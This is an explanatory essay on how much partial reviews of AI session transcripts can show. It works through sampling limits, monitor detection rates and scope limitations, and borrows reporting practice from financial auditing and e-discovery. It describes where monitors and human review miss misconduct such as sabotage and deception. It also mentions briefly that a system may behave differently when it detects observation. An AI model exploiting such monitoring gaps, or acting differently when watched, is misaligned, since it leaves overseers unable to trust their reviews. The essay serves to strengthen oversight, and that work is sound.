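# Scope limitation and sampling disclosure in the monitoring of AI systems

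## What a partial review can and cannot show

Companies that build AI systems record what those systems do and search the records for signs of trouble, such as a coding agent deleting files nobody asked it to delete. There are far too many records for people to read, so a monitor, an automated system that is usually another AI model, goes through some of them and marks the suspicious ones. People read some of the marked records, and then someone writes a sentence like "we found no evidence of sabotage" in a safety report. How strongly the search supports that sentence depends heavily on what it left out. Some records may be left out because of what financial auditors call a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps reviewers from obtaining evidence they need. Sampling disclosure means stating what the reviewers examined, how they chose it and what they left out.

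In a clean report, the reviewers state that they found no problem. Readers can easily take this to mean that no problem exists. Confidence beyond what the examined material supports is false assurance, and it can arise even when nobody lies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, recommends two questions whenever researchers write that a drug was safe or that they saw no serious adverse effects: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the study follow, for how long? Both questions apply to AI monitoring with little change. A reader of a monitoring report also has to ask where the examined records came from, because a whole class of activity may be missing from them.

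### From activity to published claim

Reviewers usually work from transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one AI session, made up of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning if the developer keeps it. Material can be lost at every step between the activity and a published claim about it: logging, monitoring, the monitor's flagging of transcripts that may contain a problem, and human review.

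Some activity never becomes a transcript, because nobody switched logging on or because an agreement with a customer rules out keeping the data. Cleaning can then remove some of what was logged. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other institutions, describes the normal preparation of a log database as removing incomplete runs, filtering out sensitive or personal information, and standardising formats. Its example analysis, of AI agents attempting cybersecurity challenges, kept only the runs marked complete. That suits a check on whether a test worked as intended, but a review looking for misconduct could miss important evidence if it excludes runs that crashed or that somebody stopped halfway.

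The monitor may also read only part of a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest restricting a monitor to certain kinds of message, such as tool calls, or to a window such as the last ten messages, because language models tend to lose track of material in the middle of long texts and reading costs money. This is sensible, but it means a transcript can count as monitored when most of its text went unread. A monitor can also fail to flag relevant text that it does read. In the guide's example, a simple keyword search for refusals, using the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", found a few cases. When the researchers read transcripts themselves, they saw that models refused in much more varied language, and that some plain refusals contained no obvious keyword.

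Human reviewers also skip material. The guide recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more transcripts. Calculating the final figure can also exclude conversations. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft pipeline for auditing AI systems in which a judge model scores each conversation against a list of criteria. The reported rate leaves out any conversation to which no criterion applies. The paper reports that such omissions were rare in its case study, but a reader who saw only the rate could not know that.

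Suppose a developer's systems produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week. Reviewers can access 900,000 of them, but not the other 100,000, which are perhaps stored on a customer's own servers. The reviewers pick 3,000 of the 900,000 at random, read them and find no problems. When a transcript they read contains a problem, they notice it 60% of the time, so their detection rate is r = 0.6.

The million transcripts are the population, meaning all the activity the report makes a claim about. The 900,000 are the sampling frame, the part the reviewers could sample from. Coverage is the share of the population that a given stage of review examined. If the developer also runs an automated monitor over everything in the frame, the monitor's coverage is 90% and the human readers' coverage is 0.3%. The developer could truthfully publish either figure, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted unless the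 population and the stage are named. A bad transcript placed at random in the million has a 90% chance of being in the frame, then a 1 in 300 chance of being in the human sample, then a 60% chance of being noticed by the reader. Multiplying these gives a 0.18% chance that the human review catches it, or about 1 in 560.

### Choosing what to read

Reviewers who cannot read everything can select items at random or on purpose, and Dubois and colleagues see a use for both. In a random sample, every item has a known probability of selection, which justifies generalizing the result to unread items, but only those within the sampling frame.

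Skipping items after a random draw can bias the sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI largely produced, to find out whether any human still understands it. Auditors may normally decide that a piece of work does not merit a meeting, but they must audit work picked at random. If the meeting does not take place within the time allowed, the work is marked "Unable to Assess" and carries the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting happens. A similar rule would suit transcript review. If reviewers skip transcripts that are very long or fail to load, they are left with a sample of short transcripts that load, and they miss the long sessions, where an agent has had the most room to go wrong.

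Stratified sampling divides the sampling frame into groups and draws at random from each. When transcripts within a group are similar and the groups differ, this gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample of the same size, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains for animal herds. (Veterinary science is a good source for this mathematics because countries that export cattle have to argue that a disease is absent after testing only some of the animals.) Stratifying also lets reviewers read more of whatever is rare and important. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but deserve far more than 5% of reviewers' attention.

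When reviewers oversample one group, the rate of bad transcripts in the sample is no longer a fair estimate of the overall rate. Suppose 45,000 of the 900,000 transcripts involve a crisis, and the reviewers read 1,500 of those and 1,500 of the remaining 855,000. Suppose also that they find 15 bad transcripts, all in the crisis group. That is 0.5% of the 3,000 they read. But it is 1% of the crisis transcripts they read, which suggests about 450 bad transcripts in the full set, or 0.05% of 900,000. The raw rate is ten times too high, and readers can't correct it if the report leaves out the group sizes.

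A targeted sample consists of items somebody chose because they looked risky or interesting. The guide has good suggestions for AI agents: runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved the hard tasks but failed the easy ones. Reading the transcripts a monitor flags is also targeted sampling. Targeted sampling is usually the best way to find problems, but by itself it cannot show how common they are. If a targeted sample turns up no problems, there may have been none to find, or the cues may have pointed to the wrong transcripts. Epidemiologists can calculate probabilities from targeted testing, but they need an estimate of how much riskier each group is than the rest. Such an estimate is hard to get for a kind of misconduct that nobody has yet seen. To learn what a monitor misses, reviewers therefore also need to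 sample the transcripts it did not flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend this, and lawyers do much the same with documents that a classifier has set aside.

### The limit that a clean random sample sets

How much does a clean random sample prove? Suppose a share p of the transcripts in the frame is bad, and suppose for the moment that reviewers notice every problem they read. One transcript drawn at random is fine with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n. (Drawing without replacement changes this slightly. With 3,000 out of 900,000 the difference is negligible.) If p were large, a clean sample would be very unlikely. The convention is to rule out every p under which a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The limit then sits where

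(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for any reasonable n this is very nearly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers surgeons the rule as a reminder for when they read of a complication rate of zero. It credits the rule to Hanley and restricts it to n above 30. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact version to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. It reports that bringing the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean items, just under the 3,000 transcripts in the example.

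But the reviewers in the example miss 40% of the problems in the transcripts they read. Each draw therefore leads to a discovery with probability r × p, where p is the chance that the transcript is bad and r is the chance that the reader notices. Replacing p with rp in the earlier calculation gives a limit of about 3/(rn). With r = 0.6 and n = 3,000, the limit is 3/1,800, or 0.17%, which is about 1,500 of the 900,000 transcripts in the frame. So "we read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found nothing" is compatible with about 1,500 bad transcripts that week among those the reviewers could reach. If they had caught only one problem in five, the limit would be 4,500.

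The formula also shows the effect of oversampling. A proportionate draw of 3,000 would include about 150 of the 45,000 crisis transcripts. If all 150 are clean, the limit is 3.3%, which again allows 1,500 bad transcripts. Reading 1,500 crisis transcripts and 1,500 others instead lowers the crisis limit to 150 but raises the limit for everything else from 1,500 to 2,850. (Each limit holds at 95% on its own; the chance that both hold is somewhat lower.) Whether to oversample depends on how bad a mishandled crisis is compared with failures elsewhere, which is not a statistical question.

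The 95% describes the procedure. In repeated reviews of this kind, limits computed this way would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular week was fine, and *Two Conformal Constructions* states explicitly that the limit supplies no such probability. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European document on disease surveillance, states that if every test comes back negative, one may conclude at a stated level of confidence that prevalence is below the chosen threshold, but that one positive test does not justify concluding that prevalence is above it. In the example, a single bad transcript among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit from about 1,500 to about 2,400, and the true number could still be far smaller than either.

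Sampling cannot prove that there are no bad transcripts. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that certainty would require a perfect test applied to every individual in the population, and that neither a perfect test nor complete testing is available in practice. Researchers in their field instead choose in advance a low prevalence they want to exclude, called the design prevalence, and then estimate how likely the surveillance would have been to detect the disease at that level. An AI developer could likewise state before the review that it aims to exclude, say, 1 bad transcript in 1,000. With r = 0.6, that takes 4,992 clean transcripts, well above the 3,000 in the example.

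The derivation assumes that the draw is random, that misses occur independently of one another, that r is known, and that the reviewers chose n before they looked. If they instead keep drawing batches until they are satisfied with the result, they no longer have a 95% limit. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this stopping problem for a related question, which is how likely the next session is, after some period of testing, to contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This is an old question in statistics, usually illustrated by a naturalist who wonders whether the next animal will belong to a new species.

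Their method works like a running bet against a proposed rate of new kinds of failure. The bettor's fortune grows with every session that brings no new kind of failure and shrinks with every session that does. Once the winnings become implausibly large, the tester may reject the proposed rate as too high. The resulting limit holds at all times simultaneously, so a tester can look every day and stop at will. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a limit from the classic Good–Turing estimator, with or without a correction for repeated looks. New kinds of failure are a harder problem than known ones, which a developer can fix or plan for, so this limit seems closer than 3/n to what people need for monitoring that runs week after week.

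### Outside the frame

The sample sets no limit on how many of the 100,000 transcripts that the reviewers could not reach are bad, because those transcripts had no chance of selection. As far as the evidence goes, all of them could be bad. Adding the 1,500 from inside the frame gives 101,500 out of a million, or about 10%. This is an upper limit and not an estimate; without further argument, the review cannot rule out a rate that high for the whole population. It is about sixty times the limit for the frame.

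A bigger sample barely lowers the worst case for the whole million. If the reviewers do ten times the work and read 30,000 transcripts instead of 3,000, the limit inside the frame drops from about 1,500 to about 150, but the worst case overall drops only from 10.15% to 10.02%. Fogliato and colleagues make the general point about their own audits, in which a simulated user talks to the system under test. More transcripts make the measured rate more precise, but it still describes only conversations produced this way. Applying it to ordinary deployment traffic or a different mix of users requires a separate argument, without which "a larger sample does not, by itself, justify inference outside the audit."

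Their experiments show why this matters. They audited GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour in 120 six-turn conversations, and the judge rated 82% of these as compliant with the rules. When they changed only the model that played the user, the rate rose above 90%. Repeated runs with nothing changed had stayed between 82% and 87%, so chance probably does not explain the increase. If changing the user affects the rate that much, there is little reason to expect the 100,000 inaccessible transcripts, which come from different customers with different work, to match the 900,000 accessible ones.

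A developer can sometimes argue from the part of the activity that a review reached to the part it did not. Li and colleagues extend their method to test sessions whose mix of tasks differs from that of deployment, but this works for a known difference. When nobody can see into the unreached part, nobody knows how it differs. The developer can then only state how large that part is and what sort of activity it holds.

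### Rare problems

Serious misconduct is more likely to involve a handful of transcripts than the limit of 1,500, which a developer would probably notice in some other way. Suppose the week contains 5 bad transcripts, all inside the frame. Each has a 1 in 300 chance of being sampled, and the reader has a 60% chance of noticing it if it is, so each has a 1 in 500 chance of being caught. The chance that the review catches at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^5, or about 1%, so the reviewers would write a clean report in about 99 of every 100 such weeks.

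A clean report of that kind is very weak evidence. Someone who initially thought five such transcripts and none were equally likely should, after reading it, put the chance of five at 49.75%. If there were five new bad transcripts every week, a full year of these weekly reviews would have about a 41% chance of catching even one. A completely clean year would lower the limit to about 29 bad transcripts a week, still well above five.

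Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to catch at least one failure when the failure rate is 5%, 10% or 25%. They assume that audits are chosen at random, that failures are independent and, in effect, that auditors recognise every failure they see. The last row of the table below adds the five bad transcripts from the worked example, with readers who catch 60% of the bad transcripts they read.

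| How common the failure is | Reviews for a 50% chance of catching one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 5 in 900,000, caught 60% of the time | about 194,000 | about 554,000 | out of reach |

The last cell is out of reach because reading all 900,000 transcripts would still leave a 1% chance of missing all five. It differs from the other rows because of the kind of failure involved. The comprehension audits are meant to detect a systematic loss of understanding, which would show in a sizeable share of a laboratory's work, so 17 audits a quarter is a reasonable number. The paper on these audits notes that at lower failure rates auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early. That seems right for transcripts too. Random samples are good at finding common problems, but finding anything as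 rare as five in a million takes a targeted search. A targeted search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on how common the problem is, so a developer worried about rare sabotage can look in the most promising places and still be unable to state how much of it there might be.

### Where the assumptions give way

Meletis and colleagues write that the simplest calculations in their field assume that the test perfectly separates infected from healthy animals, that every animal is equally likely to be infected, and that every animal is equally likely to be tested. They add that these assumptions usually do not hold. AI monitoring has similar problems.

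Clustering can reduce how much a sample shows. Animals in a herd catch diseases from each other, so twenty cows from one farm provide less information than twenty cows from twenty farms. Transcripts are also clustered when they come from one user's sessions, one agent's attempts at the same task, or copies of a model working from the same instructions. If reviewers draw single transcripts at random from the whole frame, the limit calculated from the sample remains valid. But it is more convenient to draw a few hundred users or projects and read a batch from each, and the limit then needs correcting. The standard correction is to multiply the required sample size by the design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items from each cluster and ρ measures how alike the items within a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters to 1 if they are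 identical. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the example of a survey of brucellosis, a cattle infection with ρ of about 0.09. At 20 animals per herd, D is 2.71, so a survey that would have needed 545 independently chosen cattle needs 1,477.

If the 3,000 transcripts came from 150 projects, 20 from each, and bad behaviour clustered as brucellosis does in cattle, with an intracluster correlation of 0.09, they would carry as much information as roughly 1,100 independent transcripts. The upper limit on bad transcripts in the frame would then rise from 1,500 to about 4,000. The cattle figure is not a reliable estimate for AI systems, where failures caused by a single faulty instruction could cluster far more tightly. Fogliato and colleagues similarly warn that when one generator writes test cases from one template, the nominal sample size overstates the information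 and the published intervals may be too narrow.

The detection rate causes more trouble, I suspect to most people's surprise, than the sample size does.

A value of 0.6 can mean that reviewers have a 60% chance of spotting any given problem, whatever its kind, or that they always spot six kinds of problem out of ten and never spot the other four. In the second case, if all of the week's bad transcripts share one kind, there is a 40% chance that the reviewers would miss them all. They would then find nothing in 3,000 transcripts or in 300,000, so no sample size yields a 95% limit.

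Evidence from AI judges points towards the second reading. Fogliato and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, judge the same 120 conversations for deception. The overall rates differed by only two percentage points, but of the 36 conversations that at least one judge marked as deceptive, both marked only 10. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. The judges miss different failures, or at least define deception differently, and a single value of r does not capture this. Developers can measure r by planting known failures in the material, but the result holds only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

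The last difficulty is inferring from examined activity to unexamined activity. A random sample supports this inference because the selection of transcripts is independent of what the AI system did. Within the sampling frame, this independence holds if reviewers draw from stored transcripts after the sessions have ended and nothing during a session depends on the later draw. It need not hold outside the frame. A system may behave differently when its surroundings indicate that someone is watching, and then the watched sessions are a poor guide to the rest, no matter how many of them show no problems. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves more generally that a clean assessment cannot bound behaviour after observation ends if that behaviour can depend on the assessment.

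In the worked example, the sample shows only that at most 101,500 of the million transcripts are bad. Any lower limit depends on the assumption that the system behaves similarly in the transcripts nobody can review. This includes the limit of 1,700 that a developer would get by applying the 0.17% limit to the whole million.

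## Financial audits: reporting what could not be examined

Financial auditors give an opinion on a year of activity after examining a fraction of it, much as reviewers of AI transcripts do. Many auditing rules about gaps in evidence go back to a 1930s fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company.

At the end of 1937 the company reported about $44 million of stock and $26 million of debts owed by customers. Roughly $10 million of the stock and $9 million of the debts did not exist, according to a summary that the American Institute of Accountants (1939), then a national body for the profession, sent to its members. Henselmann and Hofmann, in *Case 1*, put the fictitious items at more than 20% of the company's stated assets. The accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co. had certified the accounts. Hearings followed in early 1939, with 46 witnesses and 4,587 pages of testimony, according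 to a collection of releases from the SEC (1968), the American securities regulator.

The company's president and his accomplices had invented a trade in crude drugs. Five Canadian suppliers supposedly held the stock, an agency sold it abroad and a finance house collected the money, but all seven firms were dummies. The auditors charged 21,000 hours to the 1937 audit. They compared the stock lists with the company's stock records, checked the arithmetic, and compared prices with invoices and trade journals. They also received forged letters in the names of the five suppliers confirming the quantities.

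The auditors had not looked at the drugs or written to the customers who supposedly owed the money. They raised this with the president, who asked them not to, and they agreed it was unnecessary because the foreign accounts looked excellent and the sales agency, which was one of the dummy companies, guaranteed the accounts against losses up to $900,000. Checking more invoices would probably not have helped, because the forgers supplied them. An accountant in Georgia complained to the American Institute of Accountants (1939) that auditors spent a great deal of time on perhaps $3 million of cash and in some cases almost none checking whether $40 million of stock existed.

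### The rules of 1939

The Institute responded within months. Its council made two procedures standard wherever they were "practicable and reasonable": attending the client's stock count and writing directly to the client's debtors. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) also records how its advice on disclosure changed. In May 1939 the council recommended that auditors say in their report whenever they had left out either procedure. By September it had dropped this recommendation for auditors who could not reasonably carry out the procedure and had satisfied themselves in some other way. Readers had taken any mention of an omitted step as a reservation about the accounts, and the committee thought this cast an "unwarranted cloud" on them. An auditor who could have carried out the procedure but didn't still had to make a clear exception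 in the report. The Institute revised the document in 1942 with an *Amendment to Extensions of Auditing Procedure*.

The 1939 text also states that an audit opinion gives "reasonable assurance", a phrase auditors still use, and that the auditor is not a guarantor. The committee wrote that auditors would have to examine every transaction to catch every fraud, at a cost that most businesses could not justify. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, uses the same phrase in the model reports in *AS 3105* (2017). Those reports state that auditors plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Neither text gives a percentage, so reasonable assurance can't be compared directly with the 95% confidence level used for the 3/n limit.

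### What can go wrong with a sample

Many auditors outside the United States follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national regulators publish in their own editions. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022), the Irish edition of the sampling standard, defines sampling risk as the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same procedure to the whole population. Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as choosing an unsuitable procedure or failing to recognise an error in a document.

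A bigger sample reduces only sampling risk. In the transcript example, the possibility that 3,000 random transcripts happen to miss the bad ones is sampling risk. The readers' 60% detection rate belongs to non-sampling risk, and it would remain if they read all 900,000. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, makes the same point about auditors who check every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. It is more optimistic about the remedy, though, since it holds that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. (The PCAOB has adopted an amended version of that paragraph, effective December 15, 2026.)

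Both standards also deal with items missing from the population. Auditors cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded sales, however many they check. They have to start from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents, and look for shipments with no recorded sale. IAASA requires evidence that the population is complete before the auditor samples from it. A result from one group of items, such as the largest invoices, applies only to that group.

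Auditors have to scale up the errors they find in a sample to estimate the error in the whole account. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Dividing by the fraction sampled gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error in the account that would still leave the financial statements as a whole acceptable. The projection is reassuring only if it is well below that figure, because the true error could easily be higher than projected.

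Sometimes an auditor selects an item and then can't examine it, perhaps because the client has lost the paperwork. Under the IAASA text, if no suitable alternative procedure is available, the auditor must count the item as an error. The auditor may replace an item only when the test does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. This is close to the "Unable to Assess" rule that Bodkin and colleagues propose for comprehension audits, and it could have a large effect on transcript reviews. If 30 of the 3,000 sampled transcripts fail to load and the other 2,970 are clean, counting the 30 as bad gives a rate of 1%, or 9,000 transcripts in the sampling frame. The reviewers would then have a strong reason to recover the 30 files. The PCAOB is a little more lenient and lets auditors leave such items unexamined if treating them all as errors would not change the conclusion.

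### From missing evidence to a changed opinion

An auditor who cannot carry out a planned procedure first looks for another way to get the same evidence. For example, if a customer does not answer a letter about a debt, the auditor can check whether the customer later paid and which invoices the payment covered. If the substitute is good enough, there is no scope limitation (*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, in the edition issued by the South African regulator, IRBA), and the opinion stays clean. Under PCAOB's *AI 23*, the report need not mention the skipped procedure. The Institute took much the same position in September 1939.

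If no substitute works, the auditor has to judge how wrong the accounts could be because of the gap. A misstatement is material if it is large or serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If the gap could not hide a material misstatement, the opinion can stay clean. Otherwise, the auditor also has to decide whether the possible effects are pervasive. Under IRBA's definition, effects are pervasive if they are not confined to particular items, if they are confined but could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition.

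The combination of these judgments determines the opinion:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion vouches for the accounts with a stated exception. An adverse opinion means the auditor has concluded that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly, and a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong may not issue a disclaimer to avoid saying so, because the PCAOB reserves disclaimers for cases where the audit was too limited to support an opinion.

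Under the same standard, an opinion qualified because of a scope limitation has to make an exception for the limitation's possible effects on the accounts. Auditors may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that describes their own difficulty and leaves readers to work out what it means for the numbers. They may not write "subject to", which the PCAOB considers too weak. They also may not leave the explanation to a note in the client's accounts, because describing the scope of the audit is the auditor's job.

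When an auditor disclaims an opinion, the opening sentence of the report changes from "we have audited" to "we were engaged to audit". The auditor must give the reasons for the disclaimer but must not list the procedures that were completed, because the list might overshadow the statement that there is no opinion. For the same reason, the auditor may not add reassuring opinions on individual items.

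### When the client imposes the limit

Auditors respond more severely when a manager locks the warehouse than when a flood destroys the stock records, even though the same evidence can be missing in both cases. Under the IRBA text, an auditor who expects a restriction imposed by management to lead to a qualification or a disclaimer must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor must normally tell the board and look for alternative procedures. If those fail and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim. Under the PCAOB's simpler rule, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client significantly limits the scope.

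A manager's refusal to give auditors access is itself evidence of possible fraud. IRBA notes that limits imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and the decision whether to keep the client. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of companies have faked their inventory. Managers who have done so refuse access half the time, and honest managers refuse 1% of the time, perhaps out of stubbornness or to save money. Then about half of all refusals come from companies with faked inventory. Floods presumably strike honest and dishonest companies alike, so if a flood prevents the inspection, the probability that the inventory is fake is still 2%. At McKesson & Robbins, the auditors should have given more weight to the president's request that nobody write to the customers.

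### A missed stock count

Suppose a company has $100 million of assets and its auditor treats errors above $1 million as material. The company appointed the auditor after the year ended, so the auditor could not attend the stock count.

Suppose the stock is valued at $4 million, or 4% of assets. The auditor can count it now and work backwards through the records of purchases and sales to the year-end figure. If the records are good enough, the auditor gives a clean opinion. Otherwise, the stock could be overstated by as much as $4 million, four times the material amount, and the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. Because the possible error affects only one asset and a few figures that depend on it, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion.

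"Probably" is needed because stock also affects profit. If the company reported a profit of $3 million, a $4 million error could turn it into a loss, and an auditor might reasonably call that pervasive. The $4 million also limits only how much the stock could be overstated. The company could own stock it never recorded, and the book value doesn't show how much.

Now let the stock be worth $60 million. Working backwards from a later count could still rescue a clean opinion, though the auditor would want much stronger records. Without them, more than half the assets rest on the company's word, and the auditor has to disclaim. If management had refused access to the warehouse, the outcomes would differ again:

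| No alternative procedure works | Appointed too late to attend | Management refused access |
|---|---|---|
| Stock is 4% of assets | Qualified opinion | ISA: ask for access, tell the board, then qualify. PCAOB: ordinarily disclaim, if the limit is significant |
| Stock is 60% of assets | Disclaimer | ISA: withdraw if possible, otherwise disclaim. PCAOB: disclaim |

The standards set no percentage at which auditors must issue a disclaimer instead of a qualified opinion. One model disclaimer in the IRBA text concerns an easy case, a joint venture worth over 90% of a group's net assets. The American Institute of Accountants received a harder one in December 1939. A client wanted its auditors to examine only the head office and to rely on the company's own internal auditors for the branches. By the committee's figures, stock and customer debts at the branches made up about 22% of total assets,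 and about 90% of sales originated there. The company was well managed and nobody suspected anything. The committee still concluded that the auditors should give no opinion, and added that an internal audit, however efficient, could not replace an independent one.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

The most useful practice AI reviewers could borrow from financial auditors is changing their opinion when evidence is missing. In the transcript example, the reviewers could not read 100,000 of the week's million transcripts. Reviewers who followed the auditors' practice would put this exception in the main claim, whereas a developer might write "we found no evidence of sabotage" and mention the 100,000 in an appendix. The reviewers would say that, except for any sabotage in the 100,000 transcripts they could not read, they believe fewer than 1 in 500 transcripts contained any. If they had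 been unable to read 900,000, they would give no overall conclusion.

The distinction between limits caused by circumstances and limits caused by a refusal also applies to AI monitoring. A reviewer should report a crashed logging server differently from a developer's decision to withhold a category of transcripts, and outside reviewers of AI companies do work within limits that the companies set. The PCAOB's grounds for qualifying or disclaiming an opinion include cases where evidence once existed but is unavailable because of the company's record-retention policy. By that reasoning, a developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days has limited the scope of a review that starts on day 40, even if it deletes them for good reasons such as privacy.

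Materiality is much harder to apply to AI monitoring. The auditor in the example could judge the importance of the unchecked stock because the company's books gave its value, and so showed how large an overstatement was possible. Transcripts have no recorded value of this kind. The 100,000 unread transcripts are 10% of the week's activity by count, but one session in which an agent steals credentials could matter more than all the others together. AI developers and their reviewers have no agreed unit for adding up such harms and no agreed threshold, so "material but not pervasive" has no clear meaning. Pervasiveness is also hard to judge because the same model runs in every session, so a failure in one transcript may point to a tendency that could appear in any of them.

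Auditors can also check financial records against one another. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in at least two accounts, and a credit sale usually leaves further traces in shipping papers, the customer's own books and eventually a bank statement. This makes fraud harder, though still possible. The McKesson & Robbins forgers needed false purchase orders, invoices, shipping notices and monthly statements, and people inside and outside the company to produce them. Nothing comparable forces an AI session to leave a second record. The nearest substitute may be a record kept for another purpose, such as billing data. If customers paid for a million sessions and the transcript store holds 900,000, reviewers know that 100,000 are missing, but not what happened in them.

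Auditing also depends on a licensed profession. The standards leave sample size, materiality and pervasiveness to the auditor's judgment, which is tolerable because auditors train for years, must be independent of their clients and can lose their licence. Reviewers of AI transcripts have no equivalent licence or shared training. The claim that supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible seems especially doubtful for these reviewers, because the two AI judges in the audit by Fogliato and colleagues often disagreed about which conversations were deceptive.

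### Sample sizes stay out of the report

Someone reading a clean audit report cannot tell whether the auditors examined 50 invoices or 5,000. The standard American wording is that they examined evidence "on a test basis". In the model report of 1939, the auditors said only that they had tested the records "by methods and to the extent we deemed appropriate", and the American Institute of Accountants thought it unnecessary to describe the details when auditors had carried out the normal procedures. Publishing the sample size would not always help much, because IAASA allows auditors to choose items by judgment instead of at random, and a sample chosen that way does not support a calculation like the 3/n limit.

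Readers of audit reports can partly do without sampling figures because common standards govern the work and regulators can inspect the auditors' files. Readers of AI monitoring reports have no such standards or inspections to rely on, so they need the report itself to state the sample size, selection method and detection rate. Auditing is therefore a better model for reporting scope limitations than for disclosing samples.

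## Electronic discovery: sampling the documents a classifier set aside

Parties to an American lawsuit can demand each other's documents about the matters in dispute, and the party that holds the documents searches for them. When there are millions of emails and files, its lawyers often use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a classifier learns from the lawyers' decisions about relevance and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In what is probably the most common version, people read from the top of the ranking while the classifier keeps re-ranking the remainder, and they stop once few relevant documents are turning up, leaving the rest unread.

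The opposing party receives only the documents this process found, and the company producing them may prefer not to find certain emails. An AI developer reporting on its own transcripts is in a similar position, since a monitor selects which transcripts people read and the developer publishes the result. Litigants, however, can take a dispute to a judge, so courts have had to rule on how much a party must show about documents nobody read.

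### The elusion test

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. To calculate it, a party needs to know how many relevant documents it missed, which an elusion test estimates. Reviewers draw a random sample from the unread, low-ranking documents that were set aside, label each one as relevant or not, and scale up the count to the whole pile. Relativity's *Project Validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used review program, calls the relevant share of this pile the elusion rate.

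Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. It hands over 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant, and sets the other 900,000 aside. Reviewers label 2,000 random documents from the set-aside pile and find 18 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.9%, which implies that about 8,100 relevant documents are still in the pile. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 88,100, or about 91%.

Eighteen is a small count, so the estimate is rough. The exact 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.53% to 1.42%, which corresponds to between 4,800 and 12,800 missed documents and recall between 86% and 94%.

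A low elusion rate sounds like good news, but it can go with terrible recall if relevant documents are rare. Suppose the reviewers find only one relevant document in their 2,000. The elusion rate is then 0.05% and the estimate is 450 missed documents. Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents the review found:

| Relevant documents found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
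|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 450 | 99% |
| 4,500 | 450 | 91% |
| 300 | 450 | 40% |
| 50 | 450 | 10% |

In the third row, the 95% interval for recall runs from 11% to 96%, so the test shows almost nothing about recall. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a similar warning. If 1% of a collection is relevant, and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be as low as 50%.

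AI monitoring will usually fall in the lower rows of the table, because serious misconduct is rare. A developer might truthfully report that it checked 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found one that was bad. Readers still could not tell whether the monitor catches most bad transcripts or hardly any. They would also need to know how many bad transcripts the monitor had caught, and even then the interval might be too wide to be useful.

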